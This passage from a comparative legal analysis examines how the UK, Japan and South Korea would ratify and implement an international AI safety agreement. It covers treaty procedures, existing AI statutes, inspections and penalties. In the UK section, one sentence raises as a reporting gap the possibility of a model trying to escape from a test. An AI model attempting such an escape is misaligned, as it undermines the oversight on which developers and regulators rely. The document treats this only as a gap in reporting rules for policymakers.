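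This practice gives Parliament most of its influence over treaties. Callanan told the Lords that Parliament could deny the government the legislation a treaty needs, and that his party was trying to do so in one case, apparently the Chagos treaty. Members can also amend a bill, but not a treaty. But Goldsmith objected that by the time a bill arrives, the government has settled the policy, and the bill may cover only part of the treaty. Chapman conceded that debating the bill was not a full substitute for examining the treaty.

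### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

The UK government conducts foreign relations for the whole country, but the devolved governments carry out treaties in the fields they control. These include health and education in all three devolved nations, and policing and the courts in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Parliament in Westminster could probably legislate for most of the example agreement without entering those fields, since data protection and national security remain its responsibility. It would still have to adapt the inspections to local institutions. In Glasgow, for instance, an inspector would need a warrant from a Scottish court, and Scottish prosecutors would bring any criminal case.

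By convention, Westminster does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the consent of the devolved legislature. The Supreme Court held in *Miller* that courts cannot enforce this convention, so a Scottish or Welsh refusal could not stop an AI act, though it could embarrass the government. The devolved legislatures have even less influence over the treaty itself. One speaker in the Lords debate said that the 21 days were over by the time their committees had met and replied.

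Northern Ireland may also have to follow some EU rules, because the EU has proposed applying its AI Act there to a limited extent under the post-Brexit agreement on Northern Ireland's trade. Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of March 2026, that this would happen only if a joint UK–EU committee agreed. A developer in Belfast could then have to report incidents under both the EU's law and a British AI act, so the two should at least define an incident the same way.

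### The example agreement under current law

The UK has no general AI statute. Developers have to follow laws on data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In another answer in February 2026, Narayan said the government believes the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated where people use them. That approach leaves training almost unregulated, apart from rules on the data used.

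| Duty | What UK law offers | What an act would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A: notice before training | No equivalent | A duty to notify a named authority above a set threshold |
| B: incident reports within 72 hours | Reports of personal data breaches; wider cyber reporting in a pending bill | A broader definition of an incident, and permission to send reports abroad |
| C: international inspections | Data protection inspections and voluntary model tests | A right of entry for foreign inspectors, including to government sites |
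| D: revision of the annex | No equivalent | A way to update the threshold |
| E: penalties | Fines for breaches of existing laws | Fines and offences for the new duties |

The data protection regulator has the most useful existing powers. It can demand information, inspect premises and fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But it can use them only to protect personal data, so it could not investigate a training run just because the model might be dangerous.

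The AI Security Institute, by contrast, has the expertise but no legal powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents. The ten gaps it identified include weak controls on training and internal use, no power to halt a release, and poor protection for whistleblowers. Each of the example agreement's first three duties would at least partly fill one of these gaps.

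The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed at the end of November 2026, would help with Duty B. It brings data centres into the scope of cyber security law and requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Like the Chinese rules on cyber incidents, however, it bases reporting on harm to networks. A hospital would report an attack by an AI agent, but a developer might not have to report that its model had tried to escape from a test. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government was considering how to identify and report "near misses".

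A late government amendment would go further, letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith opposes the clause, partly because the government introduced it so late that Parliament had little chance to examine it. Even if the amendment becomes law, it would not be enough for Duty C, which gives international inspectors, rather than British officials, access to laboratories, including those whose models no essential service uses.

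### Prospects for an AI bill

Burnham told a Commons committee on 30 November 2026 that agreement on international principles should come before further national legislation. The government has set no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament's human rights committee had called for a comprehensive AI law in September, and the government replied by stressing the role of existing regulators.

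A week after Burnham spoke, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Most of their developers are in the United States and China, and Reynolds warned that Britain could lose access to their technology if it regulated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His position is hard to reconcile with the amendment to the cyber bill, unless ministers want the power to order tests but would rarely use it.

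The concern about access has some basis. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But this concern is a much weaker argument against implementing a treaty. If the United States and China were parties to the example agreement, a developer could not avoid notification or inspection by keeping its model out of Britain.

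Putting the international agreement first creates a different problem, because it could delay ratification. If the Manchester Compact were a binding treaty, the UK would normally legislate before ratifying it. A government that began drafting only after the November 2027 summit might not have an act until 2029, since it would have to settle the policy, consult developers and take a bill through both Houses. It could save much of that time by publishing a draft bill during the negotiations.

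Burnham has already suggested something close to Duty C. He said that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", could check how developers manage risks, according to the transcript that the committee member Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Developers could agree to this voluntarily, as they do with the institute's tests, but an expert without legal powers would have to leave if asked.

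### What a short implementing act would contain

An act to carry out the example agreement could be fairly short if it left technical details to regulations. It would require developers to notify an authority before large training runs and to report serious incidents soon enough for the government to meet its own 72-hour deadline. It would also set penalties for failing to notify or report, and let the authority pass the reports to other governments.

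The act would have to define which training runs count as British. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its researchers can train a model on computers in another country. If the act applied only to data centres in the UK, it would not cover such a run. Applying it to any run that people in the UK direct would solve this, but some developers would then have to give notice in two countries.

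The act would give named international inspectors a right of entry, require a warrant if the owner refused, and make it an offence to obstruct them. Inspectors who disclosed what they saw would also commit an offence. The act would have to state that it binds the Crown. Otherwise, courts would presume that it does not apply to the government, and a Ministry of Defence laboratory could turn the inspectors away. The act could also let ministers choose when each part takes effect, so that Parliament could pass it early and developers' duties could start on the day the agreement bound the UK.

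The AI Security Institute (AISI) looks like the natural authority, but the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours a narrow bill on the most advanced AI, argues against making AISI a regulator. Developers share information with AISI as a trusted technical body and might share less with an organisation that could fine them. The UK could instead give the legal powers to a separate regulator, with AISI advising it, although the regulator would still need enough experts of its own to understand the advice.

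An act could define the models it covers by what they can do rather than by computing power. The draft *UK ASI Security Bill*, by the campaign group ControlAI, does this by listing dangerous capabilities such as independently breaking into computer systems. This approach would work for incident reports and inspections, but it suits Duty A less well, because nobody can measure what a model can do before it is trained. Developers would have to report a forecast, and a cautious developer and an optimistic one could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

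### Changes to the annex

The 2010 Act excludes decisions made under a treaty unless they amend or replace all or part of it. If the agreement's committee revised the training threshold under Duty D, the change would probably count as an amendment, since an annex is normally part of the treaty. But the Act requires ministers to wait 21 days only before ratification, which it defines as depositing a formal instrument or notifying the other parties that domestic procedures are complete. If the agreement made new thresholds binding automatically, the UK would have nothing to ratify, so the Act would not give Parliament a say.

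The UK would still have to bring the revised threshold into domestic law. An act could refer to the annex "as amended from time to time", as the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 lets ministers do in regulations on international shipping standards. Alternatively, the AI act could contain the threshold and let ministers amend it by regulations, under what lawyers call a Henry VIII power. Parliament can require both Houses to approve such regulations, or let them stand unless one House objects.

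Speed is the main argument for giving ministers wide powers. A bill can take a year, during which the UK would be in breach of the agreement and developers could train models that other countries already restricted. The Tony Blair Institute also supports delegating thresholds and reporting formats because the technology changes quickly.

The case against them is stronger in the UK than in many other countries because Parliament has so little say over the treaty. It might never vote on the agreement or on a later committee decision that extended criminal penalties to dozens more companies. Parliament can accept or reject regulations but cannot amend them, and the Commons has not rejected any under the objection procedure since 1979. Smith similarly complains about the broad discretion that the cyber bill amendment would give ministers.

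A limited power would meet most of these objections. Parliament could let ministers copy the committee's new figure into UK law but not create offences or raise penalties. If the committee raised the threshold, fewer developers would have to give notice, so the regulations could take effect unless Parliament objected. If it lowered the threshold, both Houses would have to approve the regulations first. The agreement would need to allow several months for this, especially if the committee decided in July.

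### The Framework Convention

The UK has not ratified the Framework Convention. Shabana Mahmood, then lord chancellor, signed it in Vilnius on the day it opened for signature, according to the Law Gazette. In October 2026, more than two years later, the Dutch Treaty Database showed neither a British ratification nor a declaration on how the UK would treat private companies.

In a June 2026 exchange recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the Lords asked when the UK would ratify the convention and how it would carry it out. The minister gave no date. She said the convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and let each country rely on sector-by-sector regulation, which suited the UK's approach.

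Her answer makes the delay harder to explain. If existing laws are nearly enough, the government needs little new legislation and could complete the 21-day procedure within a few months. Ministers do not need Parliament's approval, so Parliament is not causing the delay. A more likely reason is that the government has not settled its domestic policy. It said around the time of signature that ratification would mean enhancing "existing laws and measures", and if it made a declaration on private companies, it would face questions about which measures it meant. The government may also have given the convention lower priority because of its relations with the United States, which signed under President Biden but has since become more hostile to international AI rules.

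British ratification would be useful to the other signatories. The UK belongs to the Council of Europe but not to the EU, so its ratification would be the first to count towards the three required from Council members.

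## Approving and implementing an AI agreement in Japan

Japan's Cabinet, unlike British ministers, needs the approval of parliament, the Diet, before it can join an important treaty. The Diet seldom refuses. Delays usually happen because Japan joins a treaty only once its domestic law fully complies. This held up one convention for eight years after the Diet approved it and another for fourteen. Japan's AI law of 2025 would implement very little of the example agreement, but the government is preparing to amend the law.

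### The Diet's vote

Article 73(3) of the Constitution lets the Cabinet conclude treaties with the Diet's approval, given beforehand or, "depending on circumstances", afterwards. Under the previous constitution, the Emperor concluded treaties and the treaty clause gave parliament no role, as 頴原 (Ebara) explains in a study of the government's position on Diet approval.

Under Article 61, the lower house, the House of Representatives, can approve a treaty without the consent of the upper house, the House of Councillors. The lower house's decision stands if the upper house disagrees and a joint committee cannot settle the matter, or if the upper house takes no final vote within 30 days of receiving the treaty, not counting recesses. The revised security treaty with the United States passed under the 30-day rule in June 1960, despite mass protests. In April 2008 the upper house, then under opposition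 control, rejected an agreement on the costs of American bases, but the lower house's approval stood.

The 30 days have to fall within a session. An ordinary session lasts 150 days, so one that opened on 22 January 2027 would end on 20 June unless the Diet extended it. The government could be sure of a treaty's approval if the lower house passed it by about 20 May.

Ordinary bills are harder to pass than treaties are to approve. If the upper house rejects a bill, the lower house can override it only with a two-thirds vote of the members present. A government with a narrow lower house majority could therefore win approval for an AI agreement but fail to pass the law needed to carry it out.

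### The Ohira principles

The Constitution does not define which agreements need the Diet's approval. The government still follows a statement that Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira made to the lower house's Foreign Affairs Committee on 20 February 1974. According to the committee's record, the Cabinet must submit an agreement in any of three categories:

- It involves legislation, because Japan would have to pass a new law or keep an existing one. Transfers of territory also belong here.
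- It commits Japan to spending beyond what the budget or existing laws allow.
- It is politically important, in the sense that it legally defines basic relations between states, and for that reason requires ratification.

The Cabinet can conclude other agreements alone, as executive agreements, if it can carry them out under existing laws, budgets and approved treaties. Many take the form of an exchange of notes, but Ohira said that content, not form, determines whether the Diet must approve an agreement.

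The Cabinet applies this test itself, so the Diet is in a weak position if it disagrees. In a March 1974 Diet exchange reproduced by 濵本 (2001), a committee member named Ishino pointed out that an agreement could bind Japan internationally even if the Diet would not accept it.

Non-binding arrangements fall outside the principles. A Diet member named Yamanaka argued that the guidelines for defence cooperation with the United States were politically important enough to need Diet approval. In answers prepared by its legal adviser, the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government took the position that the guidelines created no international rights or duties and did not oblige either government to legislate or spend money. The Cabinet could similarly sign a non-binding joint statement on AI incidents without a Diet vote, even if the statement were politically important.

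### Sorting the example agreement

The example agreement would clearly need approval under the first category, because notification before training (Duty A), inspections of private premises (C) and penalties (E) all require legislation. The second category would also apply if Japan had to help pay for the inspectors and had not yet budgeted for it. Whether the agreement defines "basic relations" between states is debatable, but falling under one category is enough to require approval.

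Duty B, which requires incident reports within 72 hours, is the best candidate for an executive agreement. If Japanese law already required developers to report incidents and let officials share the reports abroad, the Cabinet could promise to pass on whatever it received. But if it promised that developers would always have to report, Japan would have to keep that law, and the agreement would fall into the first category.

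A committee's revision of the annex (D) would probably not need a new vote if the Diet had approved the committee's power along with the rest of the agreement. Ohira's statement includes a close precedent. An agreement on nuclear cooperation with the United States limited how much enriched uranium Japan could receive, and the government took the view that it could change that limit later by exchange of notes. Ohira had promised to report any such change to the directors of the Diet committee. He also promised to send that committee important agreements on how an approved treaty would work, as soon as possible after the government concluded them.

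This reasoning would not apply if a new training threshold required the Diet to amend a statute, because the change would then involve legislation again. Formal amendments can also need approval. For example, the Foreign Ministry's explanatory memorandum on an amendment to the World Bank's founding agreement sets out the duties Japan would take on and the reasons for seeking early approval. An AI agreement should therefore state explicitly that revising the annex is not an amendment.

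Ohira's statement also covers provisional application, which means applying an agreement before the Diet approves it. The government had sometimes done this with commodity agreements, such as the one on cocoa, when it saw no alternative, and Ohira promised to report such cases promptly. The Cabinet might provisionally apply Duty B after a serious AI accident, but it could not create new duties for companies this way.

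### Why Japan changes its law first

Article 98(2) of the Constitution requires Japan to observe its treaties faithfully. Under the prevailing view, treaties become part of domestic law once the government promulgates them, and they rank above statutes but below the Constitution. Amending the Constitution requires approval by two-thirds of all members of each house and a referendum. If treaties ranked above the Constitution, a government could get around those requirements with an ordinary vote.

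Courts can apply a precise treaty provision directly. In 1993 the Tokyo High Court held that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights entitled a defendant who did not understand Japanese to a free interpreter, even if convicted, although the criminal procedure code let courts charge convicted defendants for costs. A developer might similarly rely on an AI agreement's confidentiality clause, but a prosecutor could not rely on its penalty clause without a statute.

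Before Japan joins a treaty, the ministries and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau compare it with domestic law article by article, and the government waits until it has closed every gap. Japan enacted its chemical weapons statute in 1995, for example, months before it ratified the convention. In theory, Japan could join first and rely on the treaty's higher rank while it drafted the missing laws.

The government can ask the Diet to approve the treaty and pass the implementing bill in the same session. It did so in 2013 for the Hague Convention on child abduction, which Japan joined the following January. If the Diet approves only the treaty, that approval does not expire, but an unfinished bill lapses at the end of the session unless the house considering it votes to carry it over. A lower house election also ends any bill before that house.

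### The cybercrime and organised crime conventions

| Step | Budapest Convention on cybercrime | UN convention on transnational organised crime |
|---|---|---|
| Japan signed | November 2001 | December 2000 |
| Diet approved | April 2004 | May 2003 |
| Diet passed the necessary law | June 2011 | June 2017 |
| Japan joined | July 2012 | July 2017 |

The organised crime convention requires states to criminalise agreeing to commit a serious crime, taking part in a criminal group, or both. Japanese law generally punishes completed or attempted crimes, and punishes preparation only for some of the gravest. The government proposed a conspiracy offence covering more than 600 crimes. Opponents feared that the police would use it to monitor unions and campaign groups. Three bills lapsed when prime ministers dissolved the lower house in 2003, 2005 and 2009.

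The cybercrime convention was much less controversial. It required Japan to punish the creation of computer viruses, among other things, and to let investigators have data preserved. But the government put these changes in the same bills as the conspiracy offence in 2004 and 2005, so they lapsed together. A later government separated them, and the Diet passed the cybercrime law in June 2011. Japan joined the convention a year later, soon after the law's rules on investigations took effect.

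In 2017 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government proposed the organised crime law again, arguing that Japan needed it before the Tokyo Olympics. The new version covered 277 crimes, applied only to organised criminal groups and required someone to have taken a preparatory step. The coalition skipped the upper house committee's vote to pass it. Japan joined the convention less than a month later, relying on the Diet's 2003 approval of the convention.

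Part of this delay came from how the government chose to read the convention. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations argued that existing offences were close enough to the convention's requirements for Japan to join without a general conspiracy offence, but the Foreign Ministry disagreed. If the government had accepted the federation's reading, Japan might have joined more than a decade earlier, but other parties could have accused it of a breach.

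The cybercrime case is the more useful warning for an AI agreement, because a controversial duty held up an uncontroversial one for seven years. The government could put notification and incident reports in one bill and inspections of military laboratories in another. But if the agreement covered both, Japan would still need both laws before joining, so the negotiators would have to split the agreement too.

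### The AI Promotion Act

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. The act's main purpose is to help Japan catch up in developing and using AI. It set up a strategy headquarters that the prime minister chairs and all ministers attend, and required a national AI plan.

Article 16 lets the government investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests, and give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with government policy, as the Cabinet Office's summary of the act notes, but they face no penalty if they refuse. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) reports on a government outline, which states that some companies refused to cooperate with an investigation but does not name them.

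The government changed direction during 2026. In June, about six months after adopting its AI plan, it published a draft revision that highlighted AI-assisted cyberattacks and called for closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers (Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*). A Cabinet Office working group began considering changes to the act on 28 October. Two weeks later it discussed a first draft that would impose a safety duty, require reports to the state and allow orders backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

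The outline followed on 18 November. It covers providers of powerful AI services that could cause serious harm, for instance through cyberattacks, chemical or biological terrorism, or unexpected behaviour by the AI. It does not specify how capable a model must be for the rules to apply. It includes foreign providers if people in Japan use their services to a certain extent. Companies that only build someone else's model into a product would probably not have the same duties. The outline also gives a larger role to Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models.

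The proposed penalties are "indirect", meaning that a company could be penalised for failing to report or disobeying an order, but not just for having poor safeguards. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies and a year in prison for individuals, and also mentions on-site inspections. The 18 November outline does not include these figures, so they may well change before the government finalises the bill.

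A strategy panel presented the outline of a draft bill on 27 November. The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). A Kyodo News article carried by the Chinese portal Sina describes compulsory safety measures and reporting of serious accidents.

### What each duty would need

| Duty | AI Promotion Act | Planned amendment | What would still be missing |
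|---|---|---|---|
| A: notice before training | Requests for information | Reports from providers of powerful AI services | A duty on developers that applies before training |
| B: incident reports within 72 hours | No duty to report incidents | Reports of serious harm | A short deadline and permission to send reports abroad |
| C: international inspections | Investigations that rely on cooperation | On-site inspections, according to Faisal | Access for foreign inspectors, including to government sites |
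| D: revision of the annex | No threshold | A capability standard, not yet settled | A computing threshold that the Cabinet can update |
| E: penalties | None | Penalties for failing to report or obey orders | Penalties for breaches of the new duties |

Duty A would be the hardest to fit into the planned amendment. The outline states that regulating AI development itself would be inappropriate, and it covers those who provide AI services, so a company that trained a model without offering it to anyone might have no duties. Google urged the working group to avoid duties that apply before a service is released. The indirect penalties would also work badly here if they applied only when a company disobeyed an order, because officials cannot order a company to report a training run they don't know about. The Diet would then have to directly punish companies that fail to notify, as the outline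 already proposes for those that fail to report serious harm.

The amendment would do more for Duty B, but its value depends on how the bill defines an incident. Google wanted to limit reports to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan, which would leave near misses unreported. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary supported binding incident reports and asked for a system in which one report would satisfy several countries. An international agreement could provide such a system. The outline also favours consistency with foreign rules, so the government might accept a common reporting form fairly easily.

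For Duty C, Japanese law has a standard kind of inspection. Officials may enter business premises without a warrant but not by force, and an owner who refuses them entry commits an offence. The Supreme Court upheld a tax inspection on these terms in 1972. An AI law could let foreign inspectors accompany Japanese officials on the same terms. But a fine of 100 million yen might not deter a company from hiding an expensive training run, so the law should also let officials obtain a warrant to enter by force.

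Inspecting government laboratories raises a separate problem, because Japan's 2013 secrecy law punishes leaks of the most sensitive defence and security information with up to ten years in prison. The law allows ministries to share such information with foreign governments and international organisations that protect it to an equivalent standard. If the agreement's inspectorate met that standard, Japan might not need to amend the law, though the defence ministry would still decide what the inspectors could see.

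Duty D is easier, because Japanese statutes often leave technical figures to cabinet orders. For example, a cabinet order lists the species protected under the international convention on trade in endangered species, so the Diet does not have to vote each time the convention's lists change. The statute implementing the AI agreement would have to give the Cabinet clear limits, because the Constitution allows a cabinet order to contain penalties only if a statute authorises them.

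### The Framework Convention

Japan took part in negotiating the Framework Convention as an observer and signed it in Paris on 11 February 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database lists no Japanese ratification and no declaration on private companies. The government does not appear to have submitted the convention to the Diet. The Foreign Ministry's April 2025 summary still used a provisional Japanese title for the convention, which suggests that the official translation the Diet would need was not ready.

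The convention would need the Diet's approval even if Japan passed no new law, because it would oblige Japan to keep existing laws, such as those on privacy. For private companies, Japan would probably choose "other appropriate measures", since the November outline rejects a general law covering all AI risks.

Independent oversight may be the harder requirement to meet. The prime minister chairs the AI headquarters, so the headquarters could hardly supervise the government's own use of AI impartially. Japan's data protection commission is independent, but its powers cover only personal data. The government could designate several existing bodies to provide oversight, or introduce another bill to widen the commission's powers.

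Political interest in binding commitments also seems limited. At a summit in France in November 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for closer international cooperation on AI safety but did not sign the final document, according to *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026).

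## Approving and implementing an AI agreement in South Korea

South Korea's President concludes treaties but, like Japan's Cabinet, needs parliament's consent for important ones. An approved treaty has the same legal force as an ordinary statute, so a later statute can override it. South Korea already has a law on advanced AI models, the AI Basic Act, but it does little to regulate training and its fines are small.

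### National Assembly consent

Under Article 73 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987), the President concludes and ratifies treaties. Article 60(1) gives the National Assembly, the single-chamber parliament, the right to consent to seven categories:

- treaties on mutual assistance or mutual security
- treaties concerning important international organisations
- treaties of friendship, trade and navigation
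- treaties that restrict sovereignty
- peace treaties
- treaties that place an important financial obligation on the state or people
- treaties related to legislative matters.

The example agreement clearly falls into the last category, because notification (Duty A), inspections (Duty C) and penalties (Duty E) all restrict rights, which the constitution allows only by statute. Admitting foreign inspectors to state laboratories would also restrict sovereignty. A permanent inspectorate might count as an important international organisation, and South Korea's share of the costs as an important financial obligation, but one category is enough. Only Duty B might fall outside all seven categories, if it required the government only to pass on incident reports it already received.

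A treaty's title does not determine whether it needs the National Assembly's consent. In 1999 the Constitutional Court held that the agreement on the status of American forces in South Korea needed consent because of its content, even though its title made it look like an executive agreement.

More than half the Assembly's members must attend, and a majority of those present must vote in favour, so abstentions count against a treaty. The Assembly has 300 seats, so 151 members must be present and 76 votes could be enough. A pending request for consent survives the end of a session but lapses when the Assembly's four-year term ends, next in May 2028. South Korea signed a free trade agreement with the United States in June 2007, for example, but the first request for consent lapsed in May 2008, and the Assembly approved the agreement only in November 2011, after further negotiations.

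### Steps inside the government

The ministries concerned first decide whether South Korea needs the treaty, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty Making by the ROK*. The Foreign Ministry checks the text and its Korean translation and sends both to the Ministry of Government Legislation, which decides whether the treaty needs the Assembly's consent. Vice-ministers discuss the treaty, and then the State Council, the cabinet that the President chairs, discusses it. The foreign minister and the prime minister countersign the treaty, and the President approves it.

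These steps usually take three to four months, according to the Foreign Ministry's guide for officials, *알기 쉬운 조약 및 기관 간 약정 업무* (2023). For a multilateral treaty that requires ratification, the President authorises signature first, most of the review comes afterwards, and the Assembly votes last. Once the treaty is in force, the government promulgates it by printing it in the official gazette.

Amendments normally follow the same path, but the guide describes a shortcut that could help with Duty D, the committee's power to revise the annex. If a treaty only carries out an existing treaty, or amends one without altering its essential content, the foreign minister can conclude it as a "notice-type" treaty after consulting the ministries concerned. South Korea used this route in 2011 to amend an air services agreement with Uzbekistan. A routine update to the training threshold might qualify,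 but extending inspections to new kinds of facility probably would not. As in the UK, revisions that took effect automatically would need no further domestic approval, so the Assembly would have to demand any limits on the committee before consenting to the agreement.

Ministries can also sign non-binding arrangements with their foreign counterparts. Under a directive from the prime minister, these arrangements may not create international obligations for the state, require spending outside the budget, restrict sovereignty or cover matters that need legislation. The science ministry could therefore agree to exchange incident reports it already has, but could not use such an arrangement to make companies write such reports.

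### The Constitutional Court

South Korea has no equivalent of the French or EU procedure for testing a treaty before ratification. A challenge normally reaches the Constitutional Court after the treaty has become law, when a judge refers a question from a trial or someone files a constitutional complaint. Six of the nine justices must agree to strike down a law. If they struck down the inspection duty, inspectors would lose their access to South Korean companies, but the country would still be obliged to the other parties to provide it.

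The Court also decides disputes between state bodies, but members of the Assembly have had little success using such cases to demand a vote. In 2007 it dismissed a case over rice import agreements that the government had concluded without the Assembly's consent, holding that individual members could not sue to defend a power that belongs to the Assembly as a whole. A government whose own party controls the Assembly therefore faces little risk from such a lawsuit.

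### What statute-level rank means

Article 6(1) gives treaties "duly concluded and promulgated" the same effect as domestic laws. When a treaty and a statute conflict, courts generally apply the later or more specific one. If South Korea joined the example agreement in 2028, the agreement would normally prevail over conflicting parts of the AI Basic Act. But if the Assembly amended the act in 2030 to exempt some developers from notification, Korean courts would probably follow the amendment, and South Korea would then breach the agreement. In Japan, where treaties outrank statutes, the agreement would prevail over such an amendment. A clause in the AI Basic Act giving the agreement priority would reduce this risk in South Korea, although a later Assembly could repeal it.

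Treaties also prevail over lower-ranking rules. In 2005 the Supreme Court struck down a provincial ordinance that favoured local produce in school meals because it breached world trade rules. In 2009 the court held that those rules did not directly give private parties rights, so a Chinese exporter could not use them to challenge a Korean anti-dumping duty. Heikal (2025), in *International Treaty Enforcement between Constitutional Text and Institutional Practice*, describes the result as "functional pluralism", meaning a monist constitution with a more mixed practice.

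Penalties usually need a statute even in this system. Articles 12 and 13 of the constitution allow the state to punish people only under an act in force when they committed the offence. An approved treaty can sometimes meet this requirement. In 1998 the Constitutional Court accepted that the agreement establishing the World Trade Organization could increase punishments for customs offences, because it had the effect of a statute. But domestic law already defined the offence and the penalties. Duty E of the example agreement defines neither, so a court would have nothing to apply. South Korea passed a separate statute for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and an AI agreement would need one too.

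### The investment memorandum with the United States

In November 2025 the government signed a memorandum with the United States on $350 billion of South Korean investment there, avoiding a consent vote on one of the most expensive commitments the country has ever made. The total includes $150 billion for shipbuilding. The US president selects projects for the other $200 billion, in fields such as energy, semiconductors and AI, and South Korea provides up to $20 billion a year. South Korea may refuse to fund a project, but the United States may then impose tariffs on Korean goods at a rate its president chooses. According to paragraph 25 of its unofficial Korean translation, the memorandum creates no legally binding rights or duties.

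Prime Minister Kim Min-seok argued that a memorandum did not need the Assembly's consent (The Asia Business Daily, *Prime Minister Kim*). The ruling Democratic Party added that ratification would "shackle" South Korea and make it harder to respond to future changes (The Asia Business Daily, *Ruling and Opposition Parties Clash Over Tariff Negotiation Ratification at Finance Committee*). This concern made some sense, since ratification might have left South Korea more tightly bound than the United States.

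The opposition People Power Party argued that the memorandum required ratification because it placed such a heavy burden on public finances. Its floor leader, Song Eon-seok, asked why the government wanted a binding special law to carry out a non-binding memorandum, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First Budget of the Lee Administration... Populist Spending Will Be Removed*.

The government had the better legal argument, because Article 60(1) covers treaties and the two governments had expressly agreed not to make one. Either government can also suspend the memorandum by written notice. The 1999 ruling on American forces doesn't help the opposition much, since that agreement was binding and only its title caused doubt. The answer to Song's question is that the government needed a law to create an investment company and raise money at home, whether or not it owed the United States anything.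 But the opposition was right about the memorandum's practical effect. Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026) notes that the threat of tariffs enforces the deal, and for an exporting country this threat may be stronger than most treaty remedies.

The ruling party introduced the special bill on 26 November 2025. The United States had tied a cut in tariffs to the bill's introduction, not its passage, and soon reduced its tariff on Korean cars to 15%. In January, with the bill still pending, President Trump threatened to raise tariffs to 25%. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 March 2026, 106 days after its introduction, according to Digital Today. The vote was 226 to 8, with 8 abstentions (The Asia Business Daily, *Legislative Follow-Up to Korea-U.S. Trade Negotiations*).

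The Assembly thus never consented to the memorandum, but it gained some control over individual projects. The government can fund a project that is not commercially viable only for unavoidable reasons such as national security and with the prior consent of the relevant standing committee (JURIST, *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries*, 2026). It must also report candidate projects to the Assembly in advance. The investment company opened in June (CNA, *South Korea launches company to manage US$350 billion US investment pledge*, 2026). In September the government chose its first project, a $22.3 billion gas power plant in Texas, and the industry minister briefed an Assembly committee (Lee, *Korea selects Texas power plant as 1st US investment project*, 2026).

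A South Korean government could handle AI the same way, by signing a memorandum on notification and incident reports and then amending the AI Basic Act. The amendment would bind companies, and the Assembly would still vote on it. But if a later Assembly repealed it, other governments could not claim a treaty breach, and few of them could threaten South Korea with tariffs as effectively as the United States can.

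### The AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has separate rules for generative AI, "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields and the most advanced models, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. It covers companies that develop AI or use it in their products and services, including foreign companies whose systems affect users in South Korea. Large foreign developers such as OpenAI and Google must appoint a local representative.

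The act's rules for the most advanced models, which it calls high-performance AI, are the most relevant to the example agreement. A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations of total training computation, ten times the EU's figure. Companies with models above it must manage risks throughout the system's life and report to the science ministry on how they do so, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Ministry notices add details such as what to document and when to file, and non-binding guidelines provide checklists and forms, as Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains.

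The ministry can demand documents, send officials into a company's premises and order it to correct a breach or suspend a service. But the fines are low, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,300), and companies that break the rules face no criminal penalties, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Japan's planned maximum, as Faisal reports it, is about thirty times higher. Under Article 43, the ministry can fine a company for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required representative or disobeying an order. A developer that neglects its safety duties can therefore be fined only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem.

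Even these fines are mostly on hold. In December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). But it announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it generally defers investigations and fines. It makes exceptions for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. The grace period will last until at least January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it (Asia News Network, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

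Article 4 excludes AI developed and used only for national defence or security, within limits set by the decree. As in the EU, the word "only" should mean that the act still covers a model with both military and civilian uses.

### Gaps in the example agreement's duties

| Duty | What the AI Basic Act offers | What the Assembly would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A: notice before training | Safety duties and reports for models above 10^26 operations | Notice of planned runs, including those for research |
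| B: incident reports within 72 hours | Risk management, with ministry rules on handling incidents | A short deadline and permission to send reports abroad |
| C: international inspections | Investigations by ministry officials | Entry for foreign inspectors, including to military sites |
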